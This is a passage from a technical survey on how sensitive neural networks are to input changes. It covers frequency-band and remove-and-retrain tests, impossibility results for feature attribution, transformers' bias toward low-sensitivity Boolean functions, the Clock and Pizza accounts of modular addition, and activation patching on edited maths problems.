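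Chang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each band added when they started with the low band alone and then restored the others. The table gives averages over five datasets for the ResNet-50 version before the further training.

| Band | Sensitivity | Accuracy added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.024 | 41.5 points |
| Middle | 0.032 | 11.8 points |
| High | 0.051 | 1.7 points |

The band with the highest sensitivity added the least accuracy. Sensitivity here is the response per unit of change, and photographs contain little high-frequency content, so even a strong response to it may seldom decide the answer. The accuracy figures also favour the low band, which always comes first and so is credited with any information it shares with the other bands, just as the face or the tail is in a single removal order. The low band is also credited with correct guesses made by chance, which alone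 would give about 50% accuracy on the two datasets with only two classes.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a closer match between sensitivity and reliance. Two vision-language models lost the most accuracy when the researchers suppressed the frequencies to which the models were most sensitive. The studies measured sensitivity differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

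The importance of a frequency band also depends on image size. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the lowest-frequency component contributed 28% of accuracy on one texture dataset at 224 × 224 pixels and 47% at 56 × 56.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Few training photographs contain a grey square or a shuffled grid. If the score falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may simply respond badly to unusual images.

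Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore account for at most about 13 of the 76 points the original network lost. The rest of the loss came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

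"Remove and retrain" is a test of importance maps. The tester removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the map is good, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing random pixels. Maps from three popular methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random ones.

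Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the test no longer examines the original network. Model B, from the first section, classifies squares and circles by colour. If the tester removes all colour and retrains, the new network can learn to use shape and score 100%. That score shows that the task can be done without colour, even though Model B relied only on colour. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, but if it does not, the pixels may have been useless or redundant.

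A map's score can also improve without the map getting better. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved the scores of many maps by processing them in ways that could not have added information about the network. They attribute the improvement to the benchmark's bias towards blurry masks.

Another reply is to keep the original network and test the side effect separately. Shuffling creates grid lines, so Burgert and colleagues drew the same lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with shuffling. They correctly conclude that the lines cannot explain the whole effect, but the lines alone caused nearly half of the loss. The 27.6% figure for local shape came from a 6 × 6 grid and probably includes some of the lines' effect.

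### An impossibility theorem

Many testers infer how a network would respond to a changed feature without examining the altered output. They rely on a feature attribution method, which gives each input feature a single number. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large class of methods, including SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input.

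Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image or the training data, and both have two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem covers changes of up to δ in one feature from its current value. It assumes that part of the baseline lies outside this range, and that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

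Two tiny networks show why the inference fails. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution must be 1 for both. Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. If x were an applicant's savings and the output a credit score, the applicant could not learn from the attribution whether saving more would raise the score. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because a model may ignore every feature except x.

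Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two local behaviours a model has. The theorem implies that their lowest probability of being correct among models with the first behaviour, plus their lowest among models with the second, is at most 1, so by this measure they do no better than a coin flip.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

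The theorem leaves several things possible. A Shapley value is still a correct average of removal effects, for anyone who wants to know that average. All the methods work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the response to small enough changes. A tester can also change the feature many times and look at the outputs. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random queries detect a response of size ε with probability

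1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give about 92%. The cost grows quickly with the number of features, and ten pixels changed together need roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. For example, models A and B both classify the training data perfectly, but a faithful ranking must put shape first for A and colour first for B, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves shape and colour unranked, which makes it incomplete.

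## Why do some networks learn insensitive functions more easily?

Networks probably learn insensitive functions more easily when many settings of their parameters compute such functions. This seems true of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On long inputs, a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only if its parameters are so exact that a tiny change to them ruins the result. The resulting bias towards low sensitivity improves predictions on new data if the true function is insensitive, but makes them worse otherwise.

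Most of the evidence comes from Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return one bit. Researchers can calculate the sensitivity of these functions exactly.

### Counting bit flips

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(f, x).

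Sensitivity measures the effect of flipping bits, roughly as the Jacobian norm measures the effect of tiny changes to continuous inputs. The table shows it for three functions of three bits: the first bit, the majority (1 if most bits are 1) and the parity (1 if the number of 1s is odd). Each cell gives the output, with the sensitivity in brackets.

| Input | First bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
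| 000 | 0 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 001 | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) |
| 010 | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) |
| 011 | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 0 (3) |
| 100 | 1 (1) | 0 (2) | 1 (3) |
| 101 | 1 (1) | 1 (2) | 0 (3) |
| 110 | 1 (1) | 1 (2) | 0 (3) |
| 111 | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 1 (3) |
| Average sensitivity | 8/8 = 1 | 12/8 = 1.5 | 24/8 = 3 |

Dividing the average sensitivity by the input length n gives the chance that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. For three-bit inputs, this chance is 1/3 for the first bit, 1/2 for majority and 1 for parity. A network that computes parity perfectly therefore has a consistency of zero under single-bit flips. On longer strings, the first bit's average sensitivity stays at 1, while majority's grows roughly with √n and parity's equals n. With 101 bits, these are 1, about 8 and 101.

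Suppose a network has seen only four of the eight three-bit strings, labelled 000 → 0, 001 → 1, 010 → 1 and 100 → 1. Parity fits these examples, and so does OR, which is 1 if any bit is 1. OR has an average sensitivity of 0.75, the lowest of any function that fits. A network biased towards low sensitivity would tend to learn OR. If it does, it will label all four unseen strings correctly when the true function is OR, but only 111 correctly when the true function is parity.

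### Transformers against LSTMs

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. An LSTM reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory after each one. A transformer processes all positions together, and its attention layers give each position a weighted average of values from the whole input.

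They began with untrained networks, drawing every weight at random between −10 and 10 and estimating how sensitive the resulting function was on 20-bit strings. Transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the random weights that developers normally start from, both types had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was lower.

If training worked like drawing random weights until some fitted the data, trained networks would show the same difference. To check, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to fit 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. There are about a trillion such strings, so two of the 1,000 will almost never differ in just one bit, and the data therefore provide no direct evidence about single-bit flips. Both types of network grew more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up less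 sensitive.

The two types differed even more in how well they learned particular functions. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On the parity of four of the 40 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 4, transformers generalised well. LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the 30,000 training strings but only about 50% on new ones, which is no better than guessing.

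Transformers reached perfect accuracy on new strings even when the researchers flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, as expected of a network that has learned the true function. In some runs, they eventually fit the wrong labels too after much longer training.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain this success. The tasks may suit different designs. An LSTM can compute full parity with one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1, but for the parity of four chosen bits it must also keep track of position. The transformers' advantage was also limited, since they overfitted in every run with 1,000 training strings instead of 30,000, and the two types of network performed similarly on comparable tasks when the strings varied in length.

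### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

It is possible to choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but training rarely finds such weights when the strings are long. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through the loss landscape, which is the error as a function of the weights. A minimum in this landscape is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the error, and sharp if they increase it a lot. The argument has four steps:

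1. **Attention dilutes single bits.** An average over n positions typically changes by only about 1/n when one bit flips. For parity, every flip must reverse the output.
2. **Layer normalisation can restore the difference.** This standard step divides a list of internal values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is close to zero, small differences become large.
3. **Longer strings need more amplification.** Hahn and Rofin prove that, for parity, either the weights or the amplification must keep growing with n. For the first bit and for majority, their bound on the average amplification requires no such growth.
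4. **Small weight changes destroy the amplification.** They usually move the standard deviation away from zero, which leaves a much less sensitive function.

As a rough illustration, suppose flipping one of 100 bits changes an internal value by 0.01. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 turns this into a change of 1. If a slight adjustment to the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.11, the same flip changes the result by only about 0.09.

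Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For a network with outputs of −1 and 1, they prove that on long enough inputs

sharpness ≥ as(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width).

For parity, as(f)/n is 1, which is also the mean squared change from replacing every output with 0, halfway between the two answers. However small the change to the weights, it causes a change this large in the outputs once the strings are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give the length needed. For majority, as(f)/n approaches zero as n grows, so the theorem allows flat minima.

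Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits followed the same pattern. The sharpness of transformers trained on parity rose steadily with string length. Transformers trained on majority or the first bit had sharpness orders of magnitude lower, and it hardly rose with length. Sharpness jumped in networks learning the parity of 25 bits just as the loss fell to zero.

Another experiment connects sharpness to how transformers generalize to unseen data. Hahn and Rofin chose random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few training strings. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, labeled by either the true functions or the learned ones. The transformers that fitted the less sensitive, learned functions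 reached flatter minima.

The theory describes the loss landscape but doesn't describe how training moves through it. Some transformers did learn the parity of 25 or 30 bits, so training can sometimes reach a sharp minimum. The proof also covers only encoders, in which every position can use information from every other. Most language models are decoders, in which each position can use only what comes before it.

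### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid the difficulty with parity by writing down the running parity after each bit. For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. The whole task is as sensitive as before, but each running parity depends only on the previous one and the current bit, so the sensitivity of a single step stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to produce these intermediate answers and found low sharpness even at a length of about 300.

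Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, try to turn flatness into a guarantee about new data. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of its bits. For example, with bits written as −1 and 1, the majority of three is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Multiplying each squared weight by the number of bits in its term and adding the results gives ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5, the average sensitivity from the table. Functions built from large subsets are therefore more sensitive. Lintilhac and Shaikh construct a transformer for functions made of ω parities of D bits each, and show that its sharpness grows no faster than ωD³. They then bound the error of any network that fits the training data, is at least as flat as their construction, and has no larger weights.

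They do not prove that training finds such a network, though the trained networks they examined were flatter and had smaller weights than the construction by roughly a factor of 100. The fully mathematical version of the bound is also very loose. For 10 parities of two bits each, on strings of 20 bits, it needs about two billion training examples to be useful, although only about a million different strings exist. A version that replaces one term with a measurement needs 8,192 examples.

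### Images and text

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ordinary data. They divided each image into square patches, added random noise to one patch at a time, and counted how often the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed the predicted class 0.1% and 0.5% of the time for two transformers. The rates for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, were 8% and 37%, although all the networks had similar training accuracy.

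Transformers process images as patches, which might make them less sensitive to noise in a single patch. ConvMixer also processes patches but has no attention, and its rate was 8%, so patches alone cannot explain the difference. The gap between transformers and other networks was smaller when the researchers perturbed the whole image at once.

The results for text are mixed. Vasudeva and colleagues found transformers less sensitive than LSTMs on two datasets of sentence pairs (0.2% versus 15% on one, and 3% versus 9% on the other). Bhattamishra and colleagues had found no consistent difference on two sentiment datasets.

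The transformers also classified damaged CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the convolutional networks, for nearly all types of damage. To test whether low sensitivity was responsible, Vasudeva and colleagues trained one transformer on extra images with added noise and penalised another for changing its output when a patch became noisy. Both became less sensitive and more accurate on damaged images, mainly noisy and blurred ones. Training on noisy images could account for part of the gain in accuracy.

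The penalty also led to flatter minima. In a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, the same proportional change to either has the same effect. With an input of 5 and a weight of 2, raising the input to 5.5 or the weight to 2.2 gives 11. This equivalence is not guaranteed in a transformer, but random changes to the weights altered 40% of the penalised network's predictions, compared with 53% without the penalty. The average change in its raw output fell much further, from 39.2 to 9.0, though some of that fall may only be due to the outputs having become smaller overall.

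### A theorem about very long inputs

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers have a low-sensitivity bias before any training. It considers the sensitivity at individual inputs instead of the average. In the three-bit table, majority has a sensitivity of 0 at two inputs, 000 and 111, while the first bit and parity have no such inputs. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has inputs with a sensitivity of 0 at every sufficiently large length. A Boolean function chosen at random has at least one with a probability of only about 63%.

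The theorem implies that a random transformer almost surely fails to compute either parity or the first bit on long enough strings. Kövér and colleagues describe both functions as provably unlearnable on long enough inputs, but in their experiments, transformers reliably learned the first bit at moderate lengths.

The two results are compatible because "long enough" can be very long. For a transformer of width D with L layers, the theorem guarantees at least N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of sensitivity 0 among the strings of length N. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, this is about N⁵⁹. For lengths from 2 to about 530, N⁵⁹ is larger than the total number of strings, 2ᴺ, so this bound cannot hold. The theorem gives no upper limit on the length at which it starts to hold.

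Practical transformers add a small constant in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues also prove that, with this constant, a transformer can compute a function by a fixed margin on arbitrarily long strings only if the function gives the same answer for every string of a given length. This widens the gap between theory and practice, because it rules out even majority, which transformers learn well at the lengths people have tested. At those lengths, average sensitivity is the better guide to what transformers learn, because it distinguishes the first bit from parity.

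### When noise hides the true function

The low-sensitivity bias can hurt when the training inputs contain errors. Suppose the true function is AND, which is 1 only for the string 11. Someone labels random two-bit strings correctly, but each bit then has a 30% chance of flipping before the network receives it. When the network receives 11, there is only a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance that the original was 11, so the best guess is 0. The best guess for every other string is also 0.

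| Rule | Average sensitivity | Error on noisy inputs | Error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 25.5% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 25% |

The two rules have almost the same error on noisy data, so a network's bias could easily determine which one it learns, and a bias towards low sensitivity favours the wrong one.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with longer strings. For parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, the true function is also the best rule for noisy inputs. Transformers often learned such functions despite the noise. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs on majorities of three or five bits within a longer string.

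Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions that each depend on five to eight bits. The best rule for noisy inputs was never more sensitive than the true function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed to learn the true function. This failure alone doesn't show a bias toward insensitive functions, because any network that minimises its error on noisy data will learn the wrong rule if that rule has a clearly lower error than the true function.

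They therefore chose a function for which the two rules had nearly equal errors on noisy data but very different sensitivities. Transformers moved towards the wrong rule, which was less sensitive. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised *low* sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the penalty was about the right strength. This is good evidence that the bias towards low sensitivity caused the transformers' failure in this case. The same penalty usually didn't help when the wrong rule had a much lower error on noisy data than the true one.

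### Changing the bias by design

Developers can change how strongly a network favours simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in small fully connected networks by replacing ReLU, the usual nonlinear step, with curves optimised for accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity by moving the input in a straight line between two training examples and adding up the rises and falls in the output. Like average sensitivity, this total is high for functions whose output changes often.

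The optimised curves barely improved image classification, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. The researchers then had networks output the class of the same images as a single number, such as 7 for a handwritten 7. On this task, the optimised curves clearly beat ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Both tasks used the same images and correct answers, so whether a bias towards simple functions helps can depend on how the developer encodes the answer.

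Across 16 datasets of tabular data, such as electricity records, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, whose output can change abruptly when one entry crosses a threshold. Replacing ReLU with optimised curves closed the gap. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some datasets and at high complexity on others.

The largest gains were on arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, where the output pattern repeats many times. A single curve optimised for 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

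These experiments show that the training algorithm does not inevitably produce the bias. They are weaker evidence that complexity itself caused the gains, because the program selected curves for accuracy and could also change other properties of the network. On one set of house-number images, networks with different curves had equal complexity but different accuracy. Teney and colleagues did not test transformers, so it is unknown whether a different curve would make parity easier for them. In Hahn and Rofin's theory, the obstacle comes from attention and layer normalisation, which a different curve would leave in place.

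The choice of activation function also affected which shortcut a network learned. Teney and colleagues joined pictures of digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either one was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the digits. Teney and colleagues also optimised an activation function on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Networks with this function relied more on the photographs, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

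## Can sensitivity identify the algorithm inside a network?

Sensitivity measurements can rule out a proposed algorithm, but they rarely show which of the remaining ones a network uses. The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. A network that has learned the task gets every sum right, so its answers alone can't show how it computes them. Researchers have examined the logits, their gradients and the values inside the network, and they still disagree about how many different algorithms these networks learn.

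### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59. A transformer turns each number into a list of values called an embedding. In the two networks they examined most closely, the embeddings arranged the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k and modulus p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/p. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, w is 30° and the numbers are spaced as they are on a clock face.

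The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier transformer, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 3 + 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, which is half the sum. For 9 + 11, which also gives 8, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. All pairs that give 8 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. These lines divide the circle into slices, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. To treat opposite points alike, it needs absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, but it doesn't need multiplication.

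For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows its effect on three sums that all give 8.

| Sum | Clock's correct logit | Pizza's correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

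The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, although the three sums are different (8, 10 and 0). A Pizza network with only this circle could not distinguish the three pairs. Trained networks use several circles with different frequencies, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference.

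### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

The two algorithms also respond differently to small changes in the embeddings. Let the positions of a, b and c on the circle be (a₁, a₂), (b₁, b₂) and (c₁, c₂). The Clock logit is then

Q = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)c₁ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)c₂.

In Clock, the logit's gradient with respect to the position of a is (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂, b₁c₂ − b₂c₁), an arrow at angle w(c − b). The gradient with respect to the position of b is likewise an arrow at angle w(c − a). The angle between the arrows is w(a − b), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)). This is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.5 for 3 + 5 and −1 for 1 + 7, and it averages 0 over all pairs. In Pizza, the logit depends on the two positions only through their midpoint. Moving either position moves the midpoint by half as much, so the two gradients are identical and their similarity is 1.

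Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine similarity over many combinations of a, b and c. Zhong and colleagues also defined a measure of the logits, called distance irrelevance, which they compute as follows:

1. Group all input pairs by the difference a − b.
2. Find the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, and average these.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs.

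A perfect Pizza network scores 0, because its correct logit depends only on the difference. A perfect Clock's correct logit never varies, so the ratio would be 0/0. In a trained Clock network the logit varies somewhat for other reasons, and the ratio is closer to 1.

One of the two networks had ordinary attention, which computes its weights from the input. The other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. (The paper calls the constant-attention network Model A and the ordinary one Model B, and one of its sentences swaps the names of their algorithms.)

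| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Proposed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Ordinary attention | 33.36% | 0.85 | Clock |

High gradient symmetricity can rule out Clock, because multiplying the positions gives unequal gradients, but it doesn't establish Pizza, because any function of the midpoint has symmetric gradients. The constant-attention network adds the two embeddings before doing almost anything else, so its gradients would have been nearly symmetric whatever it had learned. Low distance irrelevance suggests Pizza, but another algorithm's logits might also depend on the difference. A wider transformer with ordinary attention is more informative, because its design did not require symmetric gradients, yet it scored 99.5% on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance.

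The 33.36% does not perfectly match Clock either, since the formula gives an average of 0. The two algorithms also do not cover all the networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

### Formulas that fit the wrong network

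Another test is to compare the logits with each formula directly. Zhong and colleagues did this for the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. They did not report this comparison for the other network.

The Clock formula's 75% is less impressive than it looks, because the two formulas overlap. If a − b and a + b − c vary evenly and independently, the Clock formula explains this share of the variance in perfect Pizza logits:

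(average of |cos|)² / (average of cos²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) ≈ 81%.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found the same 81% on artificial logits, whichever formula had generated them. They studied fully connected networks with a modulus of 31, and checked whether adding Pizza terms to a Clock-type formula improved the fit. In artificial Pizza logits, the added terms explained a further 19% of the variance. In the trained networks, where distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, they explained at most 0.12%. This is good evidence against Pizza in those networks, but the Clock-type formula doesn't fully account for their logits either. It explained 57% of the variance with standard training and 42% with a modified training rule, although it was enough on its own to classify every held-out sum correctly.

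A good fit to the logits can also point to the wrong mechanism. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines a constant-attention transformer, the type that should use Pizza. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula 86%. The paper then splits each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part, using ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. For the logits produced by the absolute-value part, Pizza explained 99% of the variance and Clock 85%.

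They traced the discrepancy to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7, the first factor is −1, −0.5 and 1, so the term raises the correct logit most where Pizza's is lowest. With an illustrative weight of 0.4, the correct logits would be 0.60, 0.67 and 0.40 instead of 1, 0.87 and 0. The network still computes midpoints and absolute values, but its output is much more like Clock's.

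### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factor. For example, with a modulus of 12, a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The numbers that leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 4 are 0, 4 and 8, so only 8 meets both conditions.

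A neuron can do something similar with a wave. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 peaks at exactly every sixth number, so it picks out one remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the same wave peaks about every 6.1 numbers and picks out the numbers near its peaks. Each wave leaves many candidates, but if a network combines enough frequencies, only the correct answer is near a peak of every wave.

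McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons in fully connected networks and in both kinds of transformer closely matched the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b with the same frequency. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also proved that, for waves of this kind, logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others.

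*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, challenges the Clock interpretation more directly. The researchers downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's values for all pairs of inputs. The points should lie on a circle if a network had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had averaged the positions. Both networks produced a disc. In both, the neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, the dependence on distance that was supposed to distinguish Pizza. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

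However, the gradients still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both metrics on many new networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random 100. The two kinds of transformer overlapped on both metrics. The paper describes them as very close under all metrics, but its own figures don't fit that description well. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds differed by 0.21 in distance irrelevance and 0.77 in gradient symmetricity, and the paper's table labels the second difference "extremely strong". The researchers also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, which simple averaging would not produce.

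One possible explanation is that a network with a modulus of 59 receives only 59 embeddings, while its gradients measure its response to positions between them. Two networks could therefore form the same disc from the 59 embeddings and still have different gradients, like the two functions in the feature-attribution example that agreed at both points but had different slopes. Conversely, a network that averaged the two positions, rescaled the midpoint to a fixed distance from the centre and then doubled its angle would have symmetric gradients but produce Clock's logits, except when the positions were exactly opposite. Symmetric gradients therefore rule out the multiplication that defines Clock, but not Clock's output formula.

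Much of the dispute is about what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use the word for the calculation on each circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. McCracken and colleagues compare the circuits to two programs that search a set of connected points in the same order but store their lists differently. The table shows how the answer depends on what one compares.

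| What one compares | The two kinds of transformer |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| Overall strategy | Same: several frequencies together single out the answer |
| First-layer neurons | Mostly the same: one wave in each input |
| Gradients | Often different |
| Errors with a single circle | Different in the original pair of networks |

The best description depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract description predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs for a given modulus, but the Pizza formula also predicts that a damaged Pizza network will fail on sums like 1 + 7. A more abstract description also fits more networks, so a good fit is weaker evidence about how any one of them works.

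### Patching between two prompts

For modular addition, researchers can write down rival formulas and work out the sensitivities each implies. They can rarely do this for a language model, but they can still compare the sensitivities of two models. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) does this to test whether two transformers classify items by the same rule. It measures how strongly each model's logits respond to the item being classified and to each example in the prompt. As with Pizza, though, matching sensitivities would not prove that the models share a mechanism.

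Activation patching goes further by combining a changed input with a change inside the network. Suppose a model solves a word problem that mentions "$5" but gets it wrong when the text has "5 dollars" instead. The experimenter can then

1. run the model on the original prompt and save its internal values at every layer;
2. run it on the edited prompt, but at one layer overwrite the values at the positions where the prompts differ with the saved ones;
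3. let the remaining layers finish the calculation and check the answer;
4. repeat this for each layer.

If the answer becomes correct, the replaced values caused the change, because everything else came from the failed run. The error may still have started in an earlier layer. If the answer stays wrong, the result is harder to interpret. The edit's effect may already have spread to other positions, or it may travel along two routes, either of which is enough to spoil the answer. Fixing only one route would then leave the answer wrong.

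In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used patching to study why language models fail after trivial edits. They took 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 and the format of numbers in 336, such as "60%" to "60 percent". Neither edit changes the correct answer. They tested three fairly small open models and counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but not the edited version. For each model, they tried patching on 60 flipped problems.

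| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after changing names | 23.5% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Flips after changing number format | 43.8% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Failures corrected by patching | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures corrected by the best repair | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Proposed failure type | Localised | Distributed | Entangled |

The flip rates leave out problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the edit, so they do not show how far accuracy fell. (The next section covers accuracy on reworded prompts.)

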